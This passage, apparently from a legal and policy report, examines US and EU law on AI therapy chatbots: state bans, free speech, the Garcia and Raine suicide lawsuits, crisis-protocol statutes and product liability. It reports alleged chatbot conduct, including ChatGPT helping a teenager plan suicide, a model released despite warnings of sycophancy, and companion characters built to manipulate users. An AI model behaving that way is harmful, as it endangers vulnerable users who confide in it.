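|---|---|---|---|
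| Stress coach sends everyone the same breathing exercise | Exempt as self-help | Allowed | Outside the chatbot law |
| Stress coach asks what is wrong and helps the user test anxious thoughts | Doubtful | Doubtful | Covered if a reasonable user would expect help with a mental-health condition |
| Stop-smoking coach sets a quit date and suggests ways to sit out a craving | Doubtful, but easier to defend | Probably allowed | Probably outside the chatbot law |
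| Stop-smoking coach works through the user's low mood after quitting | Probably therapy | Barred if the company designed it to do this | Probably covered |

Both coaches are hard to classify under the Illinois Act. A stress chatbot that helps someone challenge anxious thoughts is using a therapist's method, even though stress is not a disorder. The smoking coach deals with nicotine dependence, which is a recognised disorder, but anyone might give advice such as "Wait ten minutes and drink some water". Illinois's definition includes behavioural health, and its list of professionals includes addiction counsellors, so a company cannot assume that smoking is outside the Act.

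Many telephone quitlines employ trained advisers who are not licensed therapists, and few people would say that those advisers practise psychotherapy when they help a caller plan a Friday night without smoking. A state that lets unlicensed people give such advice needs a further reason to forbid software from giving it. One possible reason is that an LLM can give dangerous advice to thousands of people, but that concerns product safety rather than licensing.

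The comparison works less well once a conversation changes topic. Irritability and low mood are common after quitting, so the stop-smoking coach will sooner or later hear from someone who feels hopeless. A human adviser would normally explain that low mood can be a withdrawal symptom, ask about suicidal thoughts and suggest a doctor. A chatbot that does this is still coaching, but if it then spends three weeks treating the user's depression, it is no longer coaching, even if the app's description has not changed.

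A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by deciding how the chatbot will respond when a user brings up a disorder, and testing that it keeps to this over a long conversation. Changing only the advertising may be enough in Tennessee, but it is not enough in Nevada, where the law also covers how the company programmed the chatbot. Designing the chatbot this way is also safer for users, although some will feel dismissed when a coaching chatbot they trust tells them to talk to someone else.

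### Whether the bans protect patients

The best case for a ban starts with the protection that licensing gives patients. A therapist who harms someone must answer to a licensing board, but a chatbot company can close, rename the product or alter the model overnight. No trial so far could have detected a rare but serious harm, so a state might reasonably refuse to let companies find out whether such harms occur by selling the product to people in distress. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) raised the concern that people were relying too much on "AI therapists" without clinical oversight.

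But licensing protects patients only from the people and products it covers. Nevada's law, as written, does not cover the general-purpose chatbots that most people use, and Illinois's probably doesn't either, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT to the public as therapy.

Whether a ban on purpose-built chatbots makes their users safer depends on what those users do instead. Suppose, for illustration, that a purpose-built chatbot mishandles 2% of crises and a general one mishandles 5%. Out of 1,000 crises, the purpose-built chatbot would mishandle 20. If every user switched to the general chatbot after a ban, it would mishandle 50. The ban would reduce the number only if fewer than 40% of users switched, and even then it would help only if the others found help elsewhere. If the two rates were reversed, a ban would reduce the number however many users switched. No one has measured the real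 rates well enough to say which case is closer to reality, though a product with therapists and a crisis protocol behind it ought to do better than one without them.

Illinois's ban on supervised chatbots is harder to justify. The Therabot trial supports the use of an LLM chatbot monitored by clinicians, but this is the arrangement the Act most clearly prohibits, because a licensed therapist may not let AI talk therapeutically with a client. The case for the ban rests entirely on the therapist's training, insurance and licence, and a supervising therapist would still have all three.

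The Act has no exception for research either. A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt clinical studies at academic medical centres until 2030 if an ethics board approves them, participants give specific consent and licensed professionals can step in. It would allow AI only as an addition to a professional's services, so a trial like Therabot's might not qualify, since most of its participants were receiving no other treatment. In that case, Illinois would be forbidding the kind of study that could provide the evidence it asks for about people without a therapist.

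Professional self-interest may explain some of this. The state's announcement, quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), lists protecting the jobs of behavioural-health providers among the law's aims. Therapists' associations also sponsored SB 903. Their warnings may still be right, since therapists see what bad treatment does. But protecting jobs is a poor reason to limit care where it is scarce, and the Office of Senator Steve Padilla acknowledges in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* that nearly one-third of Californians live in areas with too few providers.

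A better law would combine parts of several of these. Every state could ban false claims to be a therapist, as Tennessee has, and apply the ban to what the chatbot tells users as well as to advertisements. Licensed clinicians could use a therapeutic chatbot with their own patients if they monitored it and remained responsible. For chatbots that people use alone, Utah's conditions are a reasonable start, but an outside body should check a company's tests before the company can rely on them as a defence. This would leave some risky products on sale, but it would also give people an alternative to ChatGPT.

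### Free speech after Chiles v. Salazar

Talking therapy consists almost entirely of speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from most government control. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged a Colorado law that barred therapists from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in her favour. It held that the law, as applied to her conversations with clients, restricted speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have examined it much more strictly.

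A chatbot company could cite *Chiles* for the principle that a state cannot escape the First Amendment by calling a conversation "treatment", but the Illinois ban differs from the Colorado law in that case. Colorado allowed counsellors to support a young client's gender identity but forbade them to try to change it, whereas Illinois forbids unlicensed therapy whatever opinion the chatbot expresses. Justice Elena Kagan wrote separately in *Chiles* that a law that restricts a subject without taking sides would raise a harder question.

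States can also point to older cases on licensing. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld Florida's power to stop Heather Del Castillo, a health coach, from selling individual dietary advice without a dietitian's licence. The court held that the law regulated a profession and affected speech only incidentally. *Chiles* may have weakened that reasoning, since Del Castillo's work also consisted of talking to clients. But *Chiles* did not abolish licences for therapists, and the Court probably did not intend to.

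Some of these laws are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than others. The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading advertising, so a state can safely stop a company from claiming that its chatbot holds a licence. A ban on implying that a chatbot offers mental-health care is riskier if it also covers true statements, such as "includes exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy". A ban on the conversation itself is the most vulnerable, particularly if a court reads the word "improve" in the Illinois law broadly enough to cover ordinary encouragement.

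Utah's limits on selling data could face a free-speech challenge too. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling prescription records for drug marketing but let them sell the records to other buyers. Utah's rule applies to nearly all buyers, which should make it easier to defend. All these arguments assume that a company can claim free-speech protection for what its chatbot generates. Courts have so far considered that question mainly in suits over injured users.

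### Whether federal law could override the states

Congress can override state AI laws but has not passed a general law to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a law like Illinois's conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute.

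The Trump administration still prefers light regulation. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a meeting in late September 2026 at which leading AI executives endorsed Trump's plan for the industry to regulate itself. A federal law along those lines could override the therapy bans together with other state AI laws. States would have a decent argument for keeping the bans, because they have long decided who may practise a health profession.

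A narrower argument against the state laws relies on federal device law, which bars states from adding some requirements of their own to medical devices. This protection is strongest for devices that have been through premarket approval. No LLM therapist has FDA authorisation, so no company can use the argument yet. Even a company with an authorised chatbot might lose, because a court could decide that Illinois regulates the practice of therapy and not the device.

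The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets Limbic offer Unpacked, its AI telephone therapist, to Medicare patients, but does not change state licensing law. A psychologist who supervised these calls in Illinois could be penalised for letting AI talk therapeutically with clients, even though a federal agency had approved the programme.

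## Garcia and Raine: who answers when a chatbot user is harmed

State licensing boards can penalise a company for offering AI therapy, but they cannot compensate someone its chatbot has hurt. Families seeking compensation in the United States have mostly relied on product liability and negligence. Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers show how far these older rules may apply to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a judge let most of the claims go ahead, and the companies then settled. *Raine v. OpenAI* is still before a court in San Francisco. No court has found that a chatbot caused either death.

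### What the families alleged

Sewell Setzer, from Florida, started using the companion chatbot Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that the company had designed the app to manipulate users, with characters that posed as real people and as lovers. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

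On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed almost all of the claims to proceed. The Dispatch explains that a judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could win, so Conway made no finding about why Setzer died. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four other cases, and that the terms were not immediately available.

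Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his confidant, helped him plan his death and offered to help him write a note. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, they also allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. They later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on such conversations in the year before he died.

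OpenAI denies causing the death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", ThePrint reports.

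In February 2026 a judge grouped Raine with 11 other California cases against OpenAI so that one court could manage them. The people who died in the first of these cases were aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Swift thought the litigation could last for years. The families were still arguing over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) appeared on 1 December.

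### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict product liability, a company must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care. US courts apply this rule to things like cars and drugs but generally not to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product-liability claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The court treated the physical book as a product but not the information in it.

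Judge Conway similarly held that the Character.AI app was a product for Garcia's claims about faults in the app itself, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it, Law360 reports. A claim about a missing age check clearly falls in the first group, and a claim about a character's opinion on death falls in the second.

Many failures of a therapeutic chatbot would be harder to classify. Suppose a drinking coach tells a dependent drinker to stop drinking tonight, and the user has a seizure. The company could say that the harm came from an idea, like the advice in the mushroom guide. The user's lawyers would say that it came from a design that let an LLM advise on withdrawal without first asking how much the person drank. The lawyers' description seems better, because the guide's writers chose its words and gave every reader the same ones, whereas the coach's maker chose only a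 system for producing words. Developers have objected that LLM output does not fit the usual tests for a defective design, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and no appeals court has yet settled the matter.

A chatbot maker can face a negligence claim even if its chatbot is not a product. The plaintiff must then prove that the company was careless.

### Defective design and missing warnings

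California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Courts consider whether a safer design was possible and what it would have cost.

The Raines point to an unusually concrete alternative. They say OpenAI's software already blocked requests for copyrighted material, but the company chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)).

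OpenAI can fairly answer that cutting someone off in a crisis may be dangerous too, and that no company could have staff assess every user its software flagged. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If software wrongly flagged 1% of the other users, it would add about 8 million people a week.

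That is a good reason not to end every flagged conversation or call the police, but it hardly justifies giving information about methods to someone the software has flagged, because withholding that information would barely affect the other 8 million people. A jury could therefore reject the more drastic safeguards and still find the design defective.

Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the memory feature "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". A therapeutic chatbot needs some memory, because it would be of little use as a coach without a record of, say, last week's relapse. Its maker would have to show that the chatbot used memory to help the person change rather than to keep them talking.

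A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a risk it knew or should have known about. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. After that, it could hardly claim not to know about the risk, and the families will want to find out when its staff first noticed it. A plaintiff also has to show that a warning would have made a difference. Warnings to parents are likely to matter more in these cases, because a parent might heed a warning that a suicidal teenager might well ignore.

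Judges may have to decide this point separately for each victim. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself, although the mother's estate was already suing the company in California state court (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News.

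### A duty of care without a therapist

A therapist who knows that a patient may be suicidal must take reasonable steps to protect them, such as assessing the danger, making a safety plan or arranging hospital care. In California, a therapist may also have to protect other people. The state's Supreme Court established this duty in *Tarasoff* (1976), after a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her.

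These duties come from the relationship between therapist and patient, and California courts have refused to extend them to everyone who offers emotional support. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued a church whose pastors had counselled their suicidal son. The state's Supreme Court held that the pastors, who were not therapists, had no duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that it has no such duty either, because ChatGPT is not a therapist.

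But the Nally family complained mainly that the pastors had failed to get their son help, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT actively made things worse. The law treats failing to help differently from causing harm, so a passer-by who has no duty to rescue a drowning man is still liable for pushing him in. Judge Conway treated Garcia as a case of causing harm. She held that by releasing Character.AI to the public, the company had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control, and that this was enough for a duty of care even without a therapist relationship.

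Makers of purpose-built chatbots probably have an even stronger duty, because they invite people with low mood or addictions to confide in their products. If an app also says that clinicians monitor conversations, users may rely on that instead of calling someone for help, and the company then has to do that monitoring with reasonable care.

OpenAI has contested any duty towards strangers. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company is asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues there that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. This raises the question of whether a company that scans conversations "knows" what its software has flagged. If so, a company could reduce its liability by not scanning. Courts can avoid rewarding that choice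 by asking what a reasonable company in the same business would have detected.

Plaintiffs in four of the first eight California cases argued negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. They relied on the state's law against aiding a suicide. That law requires a deliberate act, so the families would have to connect what ChatGPT wrote to something that people at OpenAI intended.

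### Causation when the death is a suicide

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, so they did not hold a careless defendant legally responsible for the death. California has long recognised exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court held that a careless defendant can be liable if the carelessness left the person unable to resist a suicidal impulse. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, that distress need only have been a substantial factor in the death. Claims of deliberate conduct, like those in the Raines' amended complaint, can therefore make causation easier to prove, though deliberately relaxing a safety rule is not the same as intending to cause distress.

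OpenAI's point about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant but not decisive. A victim's existing vulnerability does not normally excuse a defendant, and a chatbot that worsens an existing illness has still done harm. The family must show that Adam would probably not have died as he did without ChatGPT's replies.

Statistics alone would rarely prove that. Take the illustration used earlier for clinical trials, where 10 in 10,000 people would come to serious harm without a chatbot and 15 in 10,000 with it. If the chatbot protected nobody, it caused five of the 15 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular one is:

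(15 − 10) / 15 ≈ 33%

A civil plaintiff has to show a probability of more than 50% that the chatbot caused the harm. Statistics alone would meet that standard only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk of harm, so a product could injure hundreds of people without any of them being able to prove causation this way.

Conversation records can make an individual case much stronger. They may show that someone was looking for reasons to live until a reply undermined one, or that their plan changed after the chatbot gave advice. But they may also show the chatbot urging them to call a relative. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals could help either side. It suggests that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to get help, but also that the software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

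### Free speech, Section 230, misuse and contract terms

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims. Courts have rejected many suits that blamed books, films or music for a death. In 1988, a California appeals court threw out a claim that an Ozzy Osbourne song had led a young man to kill himself. Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold that Character.AI's output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output, according to the Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center.

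The judge's reasoning has critics. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this part of the ruling weird and says the court seemed uncomfortable with the subject. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory. The criticism has some merit because people read a chatbot's words for their meaning, as they do a novel's.

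Even if the output is speech, the company might still be liable. Unlike a song, which has the same lyrics for every listener, a chatbot answers one person who has described their state of mind. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself, and held that the First Amendment did not protect what she said. Because Garcia settled, no appeals court will review Conway's ruling.

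Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides, so people can rarely sue a social network over a user's post. This protection fits LLMs badly because the company's own system composes the reply. It would be generous to describe the system as only rearranging text from users and its training data, though a company could argue this. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case. The defence may be stronger for a character's name and description if a user wrote them.

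Social media companies have a stronger claim to this protection, but some have still lost. Courts let plaintiffs sue over some design features, but not over those that Section 230 covers. In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California held social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). These verdicts do not bind judges in chatbot cases, but they show that juries will accept a claim about addictive design. Some claims will not reach a jury, however. Mondaq describes a New York federal ruling that dismissed addiction claims because the state's product-liability law requires a physical injury. A user who became dependent on a chatbot but was not physically hurt could lose there for the same reason.

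OpenAI also says that Adam got round its safeguards (Shafaq News' *Chatbot suicide suit* (2025)). Misuse is a weaker defence when the company could have predicted it. People in crisis often disguise what they are asking, and a company that forbids conversations about self-harm evidently expects them.

The terms of use are probably OpenAI's weakest defence. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and the Raines are suing partly over their own loss, which their son could not easily have signed away. A company that sold a therapeutic chatbot to people with depression and then blamed a user for mentioning suicide would look even worse.

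### Suits by the states, and one about medication

State attorneys general can avoid much of the argument over causation, because consumer law generally lets a state win by proving that a company misled the public, without proving why a particular person died. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits cite suicides, dangerous medical advice and designs that encourage dependence. Florida brought a similar case in June, and a federal judge has since returned it to state court (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

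One private suit filed that autumn is closer to the everyday risks of health coaching. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive and was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Pennsylvania makes a comparable licensing argument against Character.AI. The parents' case avoids the problem that suicide can be treated as the person's own decision, since their daughter was presumably following advice about her treatment. OpenAI could still argue that it never offered ChatGPT as a doctor.

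### Laws that require a crisis protocol

Lawsuits establish duties slowly and only after someone has been hurt. New York and California (SB 243) have now written some of these duties into statutes on companion chatbots.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| What the protocol must do | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service | Prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service |
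| Transparency about the protocol | None required | The company must publish it, and report its number of crisis referrals to the state each year from July 2027 |
| Reminders that it is an AI | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | Every three hours for users known to be minors, with a suggestion to take a break; for others, a notice if they could mistake it for a person |
| Penalty | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
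| Who can sue | The attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation |

A company that ignored New York's law for a year would risk about $5.5 million. California's minimum of $1,000 is small for one person, but it lets an injured user sue without proving a large loss. A breach of either law would also help a family suing for negligence.

Both laws can apply to products that are not sold as companions. New York's covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. California's covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. A chatbot that coaches people to drink less, asks every evening how the user is feeling and remembers the answer could meet both definitions, so its maker would be unwise to assume that calling it a coach exempts it.

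The main weakness of the referral duty is that it is easy to satisfy. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so a referral rule alone might have changed little. California's requirement to prevent harmful content is much more useful because it covers what the chatbot does after making a referral. Neither law requires a company to hire people to respond to a crisis or sets a minimum standard for detecting one.

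### What tests of suicide risk have found

In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025), Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested whether chatbots would meet such a standard by sending increasingly serious messages to 29 of them, including apps sold for mental health. None met the full criteria for an adequate response, which included giving the correct emergency number. About half were rated marginal and the rest inadequate. The strict requirement for a local number is fair, because a number that does not work in the user's country is no help.

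In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain, Cantor and colleagues had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never gave a direct answer to the questions in the highest risk group and always answered those in the lowest. All three chatbots were inconsistent on the questions in between. The researchers asked each question on its own, so the study could not detect the failure in long conversations that OpenAI has acknowledged.

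In October 2025 OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the 9% failure rate should not be assumed for ordinary conversations about suicide. But it also set the standard for a good reply, and an outside body would have more reason to make that standard strict.

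A newer product, ChatGPT Health, did less well in outside tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), found that its crisis message appeared unpredictably. The message was more reliable when the invented patient mentioned no particular method of self-harm than when they did, even though a specific plan usually means greater danger. Companies update these systems often, so the result may no longer hold, but it suggests that a safeguard can pass its maker's tests and still fail in an obvious case.

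Chatbot makers have made several changes to their products since the first lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts when a teenager may be in distress, and began estimating users' ages. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs in seven suits filed in November 2025 claimed OpenAI had released that model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters that same month.

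Companies might fear that such changes will look like admissions of fault. Most US courts do not let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. California allows it in strict-liability cases, on the theory that a large manufacturer will not keep selling a dangerous product just to avoid creating evidence. That theory seems right here, given the dozens of suits pending.

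### The new European rules

Injured users in the EU will soon have a clearer route to compensation than those in the US. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Older products stay under the previous rules, but substantially modifying an existing chatbot can bring it under the new ones.

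A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented it, how people will foreseeably use or misuse it, whether it can change after release, and what its intended users need. An app for people with depression therefore has to be safe for people who may become suicidal. The company remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce. If these rules had applied when Tessa's vendor switched on generated answers, the vendor could not have escaped liability by proving that the original scripts were safe.

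The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A user could claim for depression that measurably worsened, but not for feeling upset or betrayed.

The directive helps claimants most with proof. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or the instructions given to the model, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the science or technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

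Suppose a therapy chatbot in Germany fails to respond to a clear suicidal message, and the user is seriously injured that night. The family could ask for the results of the chatbot's crisis tests. If these showed that it missed one such message in five, a court could well find it defective. The family would still have to show that a proper response would probably have helped, or persuade the court that the system's complexity justified presuming that the defect caused the injury. That may be hard, because the difficulty of explaining a suicide attempt lies largely in the person rather than the software.

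The main uncertainty is whether the directive covers harmful advice. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A chatbot company will argue that its replies are information too. Courts will probably reject this argument for LLMs, because the software generates the advice, whereas the newspaper printed a columnist's text, and because the directive would achieve little for AI if it never covered such output. A workbook should remain outside the directive, and a rule-based chatbot could be a difficult case.

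Companies cannot exclude their liability under the directive by contract. They can escape it by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. After several years of lawsuits and published tests, few chatbot makers could plausibly use this defence if their chatbot missed a suicidal message.

The UK will not automatically follow the EU. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 implements the EU's old directive, and it is unclear whether the Act covers software that people download or use online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Until Parliament changes it, an injured British user may have to prove negligence.

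### Dividing liability among several companies

A therapeutic chatbot usually involves more than one organisation, and each will be tempted to blame another.

| Who | When it might be liable | What it would argue |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model supplier | The model was itself defective, or the supplier helped build it into the app | The fault was in the app maker's design or instructions |
| App maker | The finished product was unsafe or lacked a warning | The user or a clinician ignored its stated limits |
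| Clinician | They recommended the chatbot to an unsuitable patient, or ignored its alerts | They followed accepted practice |
| Employer or health service | Its staff were careless, or it kept a product with known faults | It made reasonable checks and did not control the software |

The app maker is the obvious defendant because it chose the purpose and put its name on the product. Garcia suggests that the model's supplier may be liable too. Google had contributed technology and infrastructure to Character.AI, and Conway held that it could be liable as a component maker if it had "substantially participated" in integrating its models (Winston & Strawn, 2025). She also let a claim proceed that Google had knowingly assisted the company, according to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia. A supplier that sells the same model to thousands of developers and knows nothing about a particular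 app would have a much better defence.

The division of liability matters most when one company cannot pay, and one serious judgment could bankrupt a small therapy start-up. Under the EU directive, a person hurt by a defective model inside a defective app can claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies then divide the cost between them. An app maker should therefore check the liability cap in its supplier's contract. If the cap is €50,000 and a court awards €1 million, the app maker may have to bear €950,000 of a loss that the model caused.

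A clinician who assigns a chatbot owes the patient the ordinary duty of care. A clinician who gives Limbic Care to a patient in group therapy should consider whether it suits that patient, and act if an alert arrives, but should not be liable for a reply they could not have seen. Health services are usually liable for their employees' mistakes, so in England a patient would normally sue the NHS body. An employer that only offers staff a wellness app has a weaker duty, but that duty becomes stronger if employees report harmful replies and the employer does nothing. NEDA, which received a complaint about Tessa months before withdrawing it, would have been in a similar position if someone had sued.

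Regulatory approval would protect companies from lawsuits less than they may hope. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state injury claims over the design or labelling of a device with premarket approval, but it had decided in 1996 that the 510(k) route gives no such general protection. An AI therapist would most likely reach the market through the De Novo route, where protection is less settled and may depend on how specific the FDA's controls are. If the chatbot needed a prescription, its maker might also meet its duty to warn by informing the prescriber, which would shift part of the responsibility to the clinician.

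EU certification is not a general defence, but breaking the device rules makes a defect easier to prove. Companies in the FDA's TEMPO pilot should expect even less protection, because the agency's restraint in enforcing its rules does not stop an injured patient from suing.
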